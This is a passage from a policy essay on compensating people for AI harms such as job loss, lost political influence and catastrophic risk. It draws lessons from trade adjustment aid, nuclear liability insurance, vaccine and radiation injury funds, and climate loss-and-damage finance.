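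The economist Ben Hyman avoided this problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022). The Department of Labor assigned petitions to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved more than others, so similar workers got different decisions by chance. Hyman found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. This is more convincing than the earlier evidence, and it suggests that the scheme's main failing was that it reached so few displaced workers.

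Trade Adjustment Assistance also depended on Congress renewing it, usually as part of a bargain over trade. Congress let the program lapse on 1 July 2022, a lapse the Department of Labor (2022) said would affect nearly 100,000 workers a year. By December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were waiting for investigations the department could no longer carry out, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024).

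### Proving the cause or paying without proof

AI's part in a layoff is harder to see than that of imports, which customs officials count. A firm may buy a chatbot, lose a big client and reorganise its offices in the same month.

Compensation could be based on occupation to avoid investigating each layoff. The Century Foundation has proposed opening Trade Adjustment Assistance to workers displaced by technology, with the Department of Labor keeping a list of affected occupations. Who qualified would depend on how officials drew up the list. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) sort the state's new unemployment claims by how exposed each claimant's occupation is to AI. In September 2026, the three-month average for highly exposed occupations was about 49,900 claims by potential exposure and 65,300 by observed exposure. Neither figure shows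 how many of these people lost their jobs because of AI. Through May, the tracker showed no statewide surge in such claims, though they had risen among college-educated workers and in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The alternative is to pay people who lose their jobs, whatever the cause. Suppose a million Americans lose their jobs in a year, 200,000 of them because of AI, and a fund has $4 billion.

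| Who receives money | Number of people | Payment each | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers displaced by AI | 200,000 | $20,000 | That AI cost them their job |
| Everyone who lost a job | 1 million | $4,000 | That they lost a job |
| Every American | 340 million | $12 | Nothing |

Paying every American is simple but does almost nothing for the clerk. Paying only workers displaced by AI gives her the most if she can prove her case, but nothing if an investigator like those of 1981 rejects it. It makes more sense to pay everyone who loses a job, and to pay them enough, which would cost $20 billion at $20,000 each. Developers could fairly be charged only for the $4 billion that goes to workers displaced by AI, and taxpayers would have to pay the rest. A government would still need to estimate how many jobs AI had displaced, but it could make one national estimate instead of investigating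 each worker's case.

Of these payments, only the $12 would reach a graduate who never got a first job. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal that might help her more. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would put full employment ahead of cash payments and use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education. The graduate could apply for one of those jobs without showing that AI had left her unemployed. But some 55-year-old clerks would make poor carers, so cash would still be necessary.

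### Harms that money does not repair

A citizen who loses political influence is in a different position from the clerk. Suppose a government offered every adult $1,000 a year to give up the vote. Even someone who rarely votes would have good reason to refuse, because people without votes can't stop the government from cancelling the payment. The law already forbids people to sell their votes, an example of what Calabresi and Melamed call a rule of inalienability.

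An AI company could make people's votes count for less by financing candidates, or by running so many public services that ministers are afraid to oppose it. Sending each citizen a dividend would leave that influence in place. A large enough charge on profits would at least reduce what the company could spend on politics, but that would prevent harm rather than compensate for it.

Job loss could make the political problem worse. Workers can strike, and governments need the taxes they pay. People who live on a dividend from AI have no labour to withhold, so whoever controls the dividend has power over them. This is a reason to secure their political rights before they depend on the money.

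The remedies for a loss of political standing are therefore mostly political. Legislators could limit company spending on elections, make firms disclose their dealings with officials, and give an independent regulator power to stop a system's release. The public's voting shares under Sanders's bill would also give citizens some control, but they would give a lot of power to whichever party ran the government. Dividing that power among a regulator, the courts and an elected legislature would be slower but probably safer.

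Damage to public debate is also hard to compensate person by person. If AI-generated stories mislead a town before an election, even residents who never saw them live under the mayor the stories helped elect. In a town of 50,000, paying everyone $12 would cost $600,000 and leave the stories in circulation. The same money could pay several local reporters to check them. An exception is someone shown taking a bribe in a fake video, who has been harmed individually and can sue.

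Dependence on AI calls for action before anything goes wrong. If a hospital lets one company's system read all its scans, its own doctors may fall out of practice. If the company then withdraws the system, compensation won't restore their skills in time for the next patient. A regulator could require the hospital to keep enough doctors in practice and the company to store records in a format that a competitor's system can read.

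Most of these protections would stop at national borders. To protect the girl in Azerbaijan as well, governments could agree on a treaty that lets inspectors from many countries examine the most powerful systems.

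## What compensation schemes for nuclear, vaccine and radiation risks show

The United States has compensated people for injuries from dangerous technologies as well as for lost jobs. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers accidents at commercial nuclear power plants. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986, pays people injured by vaccines. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, or RECA, pays people who fell ill after nuclear weapons tests or uranium work. The Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal heard claims arising from 67 American nuclear tests conducted in the Pacific between 1946 and 1958.

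| | Price-Anderson | Vaccine program | RECA | Marshall Islands tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Reactor owners and their insurers | Vaccine buyers, through a tax | Federal taxpayers | The US government, once |
| When the money is raised | Insurance before an accident, the rest after it | Before, on every dose | Decades after the exposure | 28 years after the last test |
| Who qualifies | Anyone an accident injures or costs money | People injured by listed vaccines | People with listed illnesses who were in listed places | Marshall Islanders with listed illnesses or damaged land |
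| What they must prove | That the accident caused the loss | For listed injuries, only the injury and its timing | Illness, place and dates | Illness, or damage to land |
| Cap | About $16.3 billion per accident | $250,000 for pain and suffering, $250,000 for a death | $100,000 for most people | $150 million in all |
| What victims give up | Claims on the industry above the cap | Most lawsuits against manufacturers | Further claims against the government and its contractors | All other claims against the United States |

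### Nuclear power

Power companies largely refused to build nuclear plants until they could buy affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Congress responded by requiring insurance and limiting the industry's liability. The owner of a single-reactor site now pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of private insurance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident does more damage than that, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, however safely it has run its own plant.

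These two layers would provide $15.5 billion with 95 reactors in the scheme, and a 5% surcharge could raise the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Most of this money would be collected only after an accident, when reactor owners would pay the second layer in annual instalments, as the American Nuclear Society notes. If the total is too small, Congress must consider whether to provide more, but it hasn't committed to any sum. The Act runs until the end of 2065.

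The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 tested the first layer. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned what they hadn't spent. They also paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. The total bill was about $71 million, half of the $140 million available from insurers, so the other reactor owners never had to contribute. The Act worked well for an accident of modest cost, but no American accident has tested the second layer.

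Critics call the cap a subsidy because people outside the industry bear any damage above it. Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The industry would pay $16.3 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $83.7 billion. On average, the cap saves the industry $837,000 a year per reactor, compared with the $1.1 million an owner pays for insurance. If the chance were 1 in a million, the subsidy would be about $84,000 a year, so its size depends on a probability that nobody can measure well.

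Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, replies that every company's liability is limited in practice, because a bankrupt company can't pay. If the reactor's owner had $10 billion in assets, victims could collect at most $10 billion without the Act and $16.3 billion with it. If the owner had $40 billion, the cap would reduce the most they could collect by $23.7 billion. Victims can therefore receive more under the Act than from an ordinary lawsuit, even though the industry pays less than the full cost of the risk.

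### Vaccines

In the 1980s, lawsuits over side effects drove several manufacturers out of the American vaccine market. Fearing shortages, Congress created a fund to pay injured people and financed it with a tax that starts at 75 cents a dose. The fund now holds about $4.6 billion, according to the policy website PolicyRisk.

If a child suffers lasting injury from a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a measles vaccine, the government must pay unless it shows that something else was responsible. The mother doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused the injury, because the reaction is on an official list, the Vaccine Injury Table. For an injury that isn't on the list, she must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. In either case, she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

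By 1 August 2026 the program had compensated 13,310 of the 26,670 claims it had decided, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal health agency that runs it. It had paid out about $5.6 billion. Injured people and their families received an average of $378,000 per award, and about 11% of the total went to lawyers, whom the program usually pays even when their clients lose. About 4,300 of the 13,360 dismissals came in 2011 and 2012, after the court had rejected test cases that blamed vaccines for autism. The program compensated 74% of the decided claims that were filed between 2006 and 2024.

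A decision takes two to three years on average, slow for a scheme meant to spare people a lawsuit. But a separate program for emergency products, including Covid-19 vaccines, has paid far fewer applicants. By June 2026 it had found 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible, or fewer than 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). That program generally requires stronger proof of cause and gives people only a year to apply. Its claims may also be weaker on average, so the stricter rules may not explain the whole gap.

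Someone unhappy with the main program's decision may still sue the manufacturer but will rarely win. The 1986 law protects manufacturers from claims over unavoidable side effects if they made the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the law also bars claims that the manufacturer should have used a safer design. Congress wanted to keep companies in the market, since a firm that earns a few dollars a dose might stop making a vaccine rather than risk a large verdict.

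The drawback of this protection is that the tax doesn't depend on how often a vaccine injures people, so a manufacturer whose vaccine is twice as dangerous as a rival's pays the same tax per dose. Regulators partly make up for this by reviewing the evidence on a vaccine before anyone can sell it, which they don't generally do for AI systems.

### Fallout and uranium

Americans who lived downwind of the Nevada test site lost their main lawsuit in 1987, when an appeals court held that they couldn't sue the government over how it had chosen to run the tests. Three years later Congress offered them fixed payments, which the Department of Justice describes as "partial restitution". A downwinder must show that she lived in a listed area during the tests and later developed a listed illness. She doesn't have to prove that radiation caused it, as Silversmith reports. This rule is sensible because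 a doctor usually can't tell a cancer caused by fallout from any other, but it also means that the government pays some people who would have fallen ill anyway.

Until 2024, downwinders could receive $50,000 and people who took part in the tests $75,000. According to Legis1, both groups and uranium workers now receive $100,000. On Jones's figures, that sum would compensate an American for a 1% risk of death, but RECA pays it to people who already have cancer or another serious illness.

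The program expired in June 2024 and stopped accepting claims because Congress had not renewed it. A tax and spending law of 4 July 2025, which passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, revived it (Kimball, 2025, *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*). The program will accept new claims only until the end of 2027, so someone diagnosed with cancer in 2028 will receive nothing unless Congress acts again. Stone (2025) criticises these expiry dates for leaving survivors in recurring uncertainty.

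The lists that spare people from proving cause also excluded many who were affected. For 35 years RECA left out communities affected by fallout or weapons waste in Idaho, Missouri, Kentucky and several other states, and people who started uranium work after 1971. Families downwind of the first nuclear test, in New Mexico in July 1945, became eligible only under a 2025 law. That law also covers uranium workers up to 1990 and people who lived near waste from the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb. Legis1 counts more than 23,000 claims over the waste alone. The Office of Rep. Moylan (2026), Guam's delegate to Congress, complains that the program still excludes some exposed communities and requires complicated paperwork.

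### The Marshall Islands

In the 1980s, Marshall Islanders were suing the United States for more than $5 billion. A 1986 agreement between the two governments ended those lawsuits in return for $150 million, as part of a "full and final settlement", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress*. The governments agreed on this sum before a tribunal had valued any claims.

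The tribunal awarded more than $91 million for injuries and $2.3 billion for property damage (Briscoe 2025). Even if all of the original $150 million had gone to these awards, it would have covered only about 6% of them. The fund also had other purposes, including payments to the peoples of four atolls. The GAO, Congress's audit office, warned in 1992 that some awards could remain partly unpaid. According to RNZ's *Nuke compensation payments in Marshalls this week* (2004), more than 1,700 people with radiation-related illnesses were waiting for nearly $15 million in October 2004, when the fund had about $5 million left. The fund had run out by 2009.

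The United States spent more than the $150 million. Various estimates put its compensation and related assistance between 1954 and 2004 at over $500 million. The agreement also let the Marshall Islands ask Congress for more if circumstances changed, and the Marshallese government did so in 2000. But the islanders had no right to a larger sum, and American courts dismissed their later lawsuits.

### Why some funds paid and others did not

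The vaccine program and the nuclear insurers could pay promptly after a valid claim because they already had the money, while RECA claimants had to wait for Congress. But raising money early isn't enough, since the Marshall Islands fund had its money before the tribunal made any awards and still ran out. The vaccine fund has lasted because each new dose brings in more tax. At the 2025 rate of spending, its balance would last about 22 years without new revenue. A single contribution from AI developers in 2027 could run out, as the Marshall Islands fund did, if AI did more damage than anyone expected. A yearly charge on their sales or computing power would be safer, though it would raise less if the industry shrank.

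All the schemes except Price-Anderson presume the cause of some injuries, and a similar presumption could help people injured by AI. A patient at a clinic might have trouble proving that a chatbot made her ill. A table of injuries could presume that the chatbot was the cause if it recommended a dangerous dose and she was poisoned within a day of taking it. Officials can write such a table for vaccines because doctors have decades of records and a vaccine changes little from year to year. AI developers replace their models every few months, so officials would have to base an AI table on the type of mistake, whichever model made it.

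The vaccine program and Price-Anderson protect industries as well as victims. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that the cap on liability helped encourage private investment. Both industries pay for less of the harm they cause than they would under enterprise liability. Congress accepted this because it wanted the electricity and the vaccines. Someone who doubts that the world needs superintelligence soon has less reason to offer its developers the same bargain.

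None of the four schemes pays the whole public for being exposed to a risk. RECA, for example, pays nothing to a downwinder who stays healthy. The payments to the four atolls come closest, since they went to whole communities, but those communities had also suffered damage to their land. None of the schemes gives victims a share of the profits from nuclear power or vaccines. They are good precedents for compensating people for harm, but they offer little support for paying the girl in Azerbaijan because AI might have killed her. They also depend on the US government still existing after the harm, which nobody can assume about a catastrophe involving superintelligence.

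### Copying the nuclear scheme for AI

Trout proposes a version of Price-Anderson for events in which AI causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have caused one. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to carry insurance. Victims could not sue anyone else, such as the cloud provider or the business using the system. This would simplify lawsuits and let insurers concentrate their money on one defendant.

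Trout also expects insurers to make AI safer, as they have helped make nuclear power safer. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants. Reactor owners also have their own insurer, whose members must join an industry body that carries out inspections. When a power company's chief executive and chief operating officer once ignored warnings, that body passed the warnings on to the company's board and the regulator, and this led to the dismissal of both executives.

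Insurers have less reason to prevent the worst accidents, however. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, they have priced nuclear risk successfully, but the limits on their policies spare them catastrophic losses. An insurer that owes at most $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion. The industry body may do more to prevent disasters, because after one all its members would have to contribute and would suffer from the public's loss of trust.

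In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest covering AI catastrophes in layers. Ordinary insurers could provide some of the money, an insurer owned by the developers could provide more, and the government could cover losses beyond that. The group includes employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and its lead author works for a company that insures AI, so many of them have an interest in the idea. They warn against copying the federal terrorism insurance program, which they call "a straight subsidy", and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

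CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop on the nuclear model, but first collect data on AI incidents so that it knows what it is covering. The paper reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million of insurance, less than the owner of a single reactor site must carry. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries are exaggerated, because a market for AI insurance will develop as one did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will cost the government nothing. This reply leaves out moral hazard. A developer has less reason to be careful once the government promises to cover its worst losses, even if the government never pays.

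It would also be hard to decide when the scheme should pay. A reactor accident happens at a known site, whereas damage from one faulty AI model could affect many businesses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". CSIS describes a similar dispute after a 2017 cyberattack on the drug company Merck, whose insurers argued that their policies excluded acts of war. Merck and the insurers settled the dispute, over about $1.4 billion, only in January 2024.

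There are also far fewer leading AI developers than reactors. If five developers had to raise $15 billion after an accident, each would owe $3 billion, about 19 times the charge for a reactor. They might have to pay just as the accident scared away their customers and investors, whereas a power company that owes money for another company's accident can usually keep selling electricity. Developers should therefore pay at least part of the second layer in advance, although this would make the scheme more expensive for them.

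The level of the cap matters even more. Trout would set it well above what developers could pay, and doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make them more careful. But investors value OpenAI at more than four times that amount. Although the company's value would fall sharply after a disaster, a $200 billion cap could still leave it with assets that victims might otherwise have claimed.

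Other proposals depart from the nuclear bargain. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm and bar them from requiring people to waive their claims. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run or modify it, would be liable for five years for such harm from modified versions.

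An Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in April 2026 would limit lawsuits against AI developers over "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), a developer would be protected if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Price-Anderson also limits what victims can claim, but it gives them access to billions of dollars. Under the Illinois bill's reported conditions, developers would have to publish reports rather than provide money for compensation, which is much worse for victims.

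Requiring insurance wouldn't fix this. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose unless the companies are liable, because a company that doesn't owe victims compensation has no liability to insure.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers a fee before they train each large model, to cover disasters too large for any insurer. The federal government once charged reactor owners a fee in return for a promise to cover nuclear accidents, but it based the fee on a plant's maximum power, so running the plant more safely did not lower it. Trout would base the AI fee on experts' estimates of the danger. Surveyed experts would earn more for answers that turned out more common than other experts had predicted, which makes honesty the best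 strategy under certain assumptions. The government could leave out a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee.

Of these proposals, this one comes closest to charging for exposure to risk, because developers would pay whether or not anyone was harmed. The money would go to safety research instead of the people at risk, which makes sense if the danger is too great for any payment to offset. But if each life is valued at $10 million, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would require a fee of $80 billion, so charging in full for a much larger risk would amount to a ban.

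## What climate loss-and-damage finance shows

Like AI, burning fossil fuels has made some people rich while endangering others who gained little from it. For more than thirty years, poorer countries have asked richer ones to pay for "loss and damage", the harm from climate change that people fail to prevent or adapt to. They have won a fund, but it has very little money. A few courts and legislatures have gone further and said that polluters owe a debt, but nobody has collected it yet.

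### Polluters, beneficiaries and those able to pay

The usual starting point is the polluter-pays principle, which says that whoever causes pollution should bear the cost of preventing it and repairing its damage. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a narrower version in 1972. It recommended that polluters pay for the measures public authorities required to keep the environment in an acceptable state, mainly to stop governments from distorting trade by subsidising their own factories. A factory that installed the required filters met this standard, even if its remaining smoke made a neighbour ill. Under the same standard, an AI developer that paid for every safety test the law required would owe nothing to the girl in Azerbaijan.

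In Principle 16 of the Rio Declaration (1992), governments went further and agreed that polluters should bear "the cost of pollution", which can include damage. But they agreed only "in principle" and promised only to try to bring this about.

The philosopher Simon Caney, in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005), argues that the polluter-pays principle leaves much of the cost of climate change uncovered. Many of the people who burned coal are dead, many did not know it would warm the planet, and some of today's emitters are too poor to pay. AI developers can't use these excuses, because the companies still exist, some have published warnings about the danger, and their investors are rich.

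One rival principle is that those who benefited should pay. A Briton born in 1990 had no part in the emissions of 1890 but still enjoys wealth that began with coal. Caney objects that without industrialisation different people would have been born, so industrialisation can't have made this Briton better off. This is the non-identity problem again, and AI shareholders can't use it as a defence because they existed before the companies made any money.

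Another rival principle is that those who can afford to pay should do so, whatever caused the harm. Caney's *Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged* (2010) combines this with the polluter-pays principle. On his view, polluters should pay unless that would push them into poverty, and the wealthy should cover the rest, with those whose wealth has unjust origins paying a larger share.

Henry Shue, another philosopher, argues in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999) that those who gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should carry extra burdens. He also argues that those with the most resources should contribute most to a common effort, and that everyone should have enough for a decent life. Under all three principles, rich countries should pay for climate change, so people may be able to agree on who should pay without agreeing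 on why.

The principles agree about a successful AI developer too, but they disagree about other companies:

| Company | Pays as polluter? | Pays as beneficiary? | Pays as able? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that earns a windfall | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reckless developer that never makes a profit | Yes | No | No |
| Chip maker that grows rich from AI | A little | Yes | Yes |
| Rich retailer that has nothing to do with AI | No | No | Yes |

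A claim for imposed risk resembles the polluter-pays principle, because it depends on how much danger the company created. A claim to a share of AI profits is closer to the beneficiary principle. The Windfall Clause also resembles a charge based on ability to pay, since its rates rise with profits. The choice among these principles matters most for a reckless developer that never makes a profit, because only the polluter-pays principle would charge it, though it might be unable to pay.

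### How payment became voluntary

In 1991 Vanuatu, speaking for small island states, proposed an insurance pool for countries that were losing land to the sea. Rich countries would have paid into it under a formula modelled on a nuclear liability treaty. Half of each country's contribution would have depended on its share of the group's national income, and half on its share of the group's carbon dioxide emissions. The formula combined ability to pay with the polluter-pays principle, and rich countries did not accept it.

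The Paris Agreement of 2015 gave loss and damage its own article, but the decision adopting the agreement states that this article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". According to Climate Funds Update (2026), a tracker of climate finance, developed countries also ensured that their duty to provide money under the agreement did not cover loss and damage. When the Marshall Islands ratified the agreement, having already signed a "full and final settlement" over nuclear tests, it declared that it was not renouncing its rights under international law.

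Governments agreed to create a loss-and-damage fund at COP27, the 2022 UN climate conference, and made it operational a year later at COP28 in Dubai, according to UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. Developing countries wanted the polluter-pays principle to guide contributions and asked that the fund be able to spend at least $100 billion a year, but they got neither. Dawn's *COP28 formally launches climate ‘loss and damage’ fund* names the United States as the leading voice among the developed countries that insisted on voluntary payment. The Dubai decision repeats that the fund is based on "cooperation and facilitation" and involves no liability or compensation.

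Without that wording there might have been no fund. Voluntary payment also brought in new contributors. The United Arab Emirates pledged $100 million, as much as Germany did, although the UN climate convention doesn't class it as a developed country. A rule that bound only developed countries would not have covered it.

In return, developing countries gave up any say over how much others would pay and when. Countries pledged more than $640 million in Dubai, $112 million in 2024 and $32 million in 2025. The United States pledged $17.5 million, about 5 cents per American, and paid it. Italy pledged €100 million but by February 2026 had not signed an agreement to pay it. Other countries pay a little each year. A critic quoted by PINA, a Pacific news service, said this makes it hard for the fund's board to work out how much it can spend.

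### What the fund has received and paid

*Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026) gives the fund's accounts for July 2026. The table compares them with an estimate of need from Fill The Fund, the campaign group that published *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026).

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money available to the fund | $474 million |
| Signed contributions not yet received | $128 million |
| Pledges not yet signed | $197 million |
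| Budget for the first round of grants | $342 million |
| Grants that countries have requested | $2.8 billion |
| Possible yearly loss and damage in developing countries by 2030 | About $400 billion |

The money available in the fund would cover about ten hours of loss and damage at the rate projected for 2030. Estimates of the need vary with what researchers count. Climate Funds Update cites $447 billion to $894 billion a year by 2030, and the Loss and Damage Collaboration's *WHAT HAPPENED ON LOSS AND AT COP 30?* puts the need at $724 billion or more. Campaigners have a reason to prefer high figures, but even a tenth of the lowest estimate would far exceed what the fund has. Without new contributions, the fund could run out by the end of 2027.

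The loss-and-damage fund's first emergency came on 26 August 2026, when floods on the Bhote Koshi river devastated part of Nepal. The government estimated that rebuilding would cost at least $4.71 billion. Eight weeks later the fund's board held its first extraordinary meeting and set aside $20 million for Nepal, plus a $1.6 million oversight fee. The $20 million is about 0.4% of the estimated rebuilding cost, or about $330 for each of the 60,000 people directly affected.

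Even this money is only reserved for Nepal, which must submit a proposal for the board to approve. As of 27 October, the fund had not paid any country, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s historic loss and damage allocation falls short of its needs* (2026). In November, at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, New Zealand's negotiators still spoke of the first funding approvals as a future event. The delay arose because the board had never set up a procedure for paying immediately after a disaster, although the fund's mandate allows it to do so, as Lowy Institute's *Nepal's floods will test whether loss and damage funds can actually work* points out.

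The Nepal case also shows an advantage of leaving liability out. In *Not the best climate for climate finance*, Awale describes a dispute over how far climate change caused the disaster. Sceptics blame geology and recent building in a dangerous valley, while an adviser to the least developed countries cites research linking the floods to warming. The board could reserve the money without settling this dispute, which a court would have had to do before ordering anyone to pay. But some board members reportedly insisted that the grant set no precedent, so the next country to flood will also depend on the board's discretion.

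Developing and developed countries have since argued over single words. In July, developed countries objected to a plan for "urging" new contributions and preferred "encouraging" them. They lost that argument but blocked a pledging event. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* that the final text in Antalya no longer mentioned the importance of adequate and predictable funding. The fund's director, Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, told Pacific leaders there that the fund must go "from being ridiculous to being relevant", according to PINA's *Global Loss and Damage Fund Chief assures Pacific of real financial action* (2026).

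Stronger wording might not have raised much more money, though. Under its rules, the Green Climate Fund, an older UN fund, "will receive" contributions from developed countries, yet Britain halved its pledge to that fund in 2026. A duty to contribute achieves little if each contributor can still decide whether to pay. The American vaccine fund does better because manufacturers pay a tax on every dose.

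### Asserting a debt

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave poorer countries a better legal argument for compensation. The judges found unanimously, in an advisory opinion, that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state that fails to do so may have to compensate the countries it injures. The injured countries would have to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between that failure and their damage, which is hard when many countries' emissions contributed to one flood.

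The judges also rejected the argument that the climate treaties replace the ordinary rules on when states are responsible for wrongdoing. So the Paris decision may prevent a country from basing a claim on the loss-and-damage article, but it doesn't protect polluting states from claims on other grounds.

The opinion is not binding. Campaigners told the fund's board that the opinion confirms a duty to finance loss and damage, according to Loss and Damage Collaboration's *What happened at the seventh meeting of the board of the fund*. Yet at COP30, four months after the opinion, governments reviewing their own work on loss and damage couldn't even agree to welcome it.

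The US states of Vermont and New York tried to charge companies directly, under laws modelled on the federal Superfund law for polluted sites. Vermont passed its law in May 2024 and New York in December. Both laws apply to companies that extract or refine fossil fuels and are responsible for more than a billion tonnes of emissions. Neither requires the state to prove negligence, so both resemble enterprise liability.

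New York's legislators fixed the total at $75 billion over 25 years, for emissions from 2000 to 2024, and divided it among the companies by their share of the emissions. This is much like market-share liability, with emissions in place of sales. A company with 5% of the liable companies' emissions would owe $3.75 billion, or $150 million a year. Vermont's legislators set no total and instead required the state treasurer to estimate what emissions from 1995 to 2024 cost Vermont. Each company then owes an amount based on its share of emissions. Vermont's method is closer to true compensation, because the bill depends on the damage, but the companies can dispute the estimate.

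Two federal judges have ruled against New York's climate superfund law. On 31 August 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes struck it down, siding with 22 Republican state attorneys general and industry groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New York cannot enforce law demanding companies pay climate change superfund*. On 23 September, Judge P. Kevin Castel ruled for the federal government in a separate case and permanently barred New York from enforcing the law. He held that it conflicted with the Clean Air Act and intruded on the federal government's power over foreign affairs. Steven Jones's *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback* (2026) notes that Castel's decision was based on who may assign liability for emissions, and did not deny that emissions had imposed costs on the public.

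The rulings may discourage other states that are considering similar laws, including Connecticut (Brown, 2026, *Judge blocks NY 'climate Superfund' law in closely watched case*). They don't bind the federal court in Vermont, where industry groups and the federal government have also sued. But the same appeals court covers both states, so an appeal in the New York cases could also decide whether Vermont's law survives. When Sannes ruled, the US Supreme Court was preparing to hear a landmark climate case (Dalban, 2026, *Federal Judge Strikes Down New York's Climate Change Superfund Law*).

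New York planned to collect $3 billion a year, nearly four times the total that all countries have pledged to the UN fund since 2023. Castel blocked the law before the state had sent any bills.

### Tonnes of carbon and chances of catastrophe

New York's formula works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Regulators could count AI developers' computing power, but this measure has the same weakness as market share, because a careless developer can create far more danger than a careful one of the same size.

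Climate damage has also already begun, so Vermont's treasurer can add up the cost of repairing flooded roads, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened. The climate laws are therefore a better model for job losses and injuries from chatbots than for extinction, though even those harms are harder to trace to a company than emissions are.

The international court's opinion is more useful because the duty to prevent harm applies before the harm occurs. If states accepted a similar duty for AI, the United States could be in breach for letting a reckless developer continue, even before anyone was hurt. But the girl in Azerbaijan could expect compensation only if she was injured. The opinion therefore supports regulating developers in advance and making them pay for harm, but gives little support for paying people for exposure to risk.

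Disagreement over the risk from AI would make voluntary payment even less reliable. Governments have endorsed the main findings of climate science, yet their pledges to the fund total only about 0.2% of one year's possible loss and damage. An AI company that doesn't want to pay can point to the wide range of expert estimates of the danger.

In other respects AI is the easier case. An oil company can say that its customers burned the fuel, whereas a developer trains its own system and decides when to release it. There are also only a few leading developers, and one may make enormous profits. If a company earned $5 trillion a year, as in O'Keefe and colleagues' example for the Windfall Clause, a charge of 8% would raise $400 billion, which is more than any oil company has ever made in annual profit.

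The AI developers most likely to pay are American, so other countries would depend on American consent. The United States led the opposition to compulsory payments for loss and damage, and its federal government sued to stop New York from charging oil companies, partly on the ground that the charge interfered with foreign affairs. An American state that tried to charge AI developers for endangering the world might face the same objection. Congress could impose such a charge with less legal risk, but it would have little reason to send the money abroad unless a treaty required it.

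OpenAI already describes its proposed government stake as a share in AI's success. That description commits the company to no more than the Dubai decision commits rich countries to. The wording makes agreement easier, and people outside the company should probably accept it if they keep their right to sue and the payments are compulsory. If the payments are voluntary, a company that admits no debt can reduce them whenever it likes.

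Before anyone needs the money, an AI fund should also decide what counts as an emergency and how quickly it will pay, to avoid delays like Nepal's eight-week wait for a meeting.

Vanuatu's rejected formula may be the most useful thing to copy. Half of each developer's contribution could depend on its share of the danger, as judged by regulators, and half on its share of the industry's profits. A developer with 40% of the danger and 10% of the profits would pay 25% of the bill. It would owe something even in a year when it made no profit, so it would have to pay part of the money in advance, while it still had investors' cash. The countries that rejected the formula in 1991 knew they would be the ones paying, whereas AI developers don't yet know which of them will earn a windfall. They therefore have less reason to refuse now than the winner will have later.
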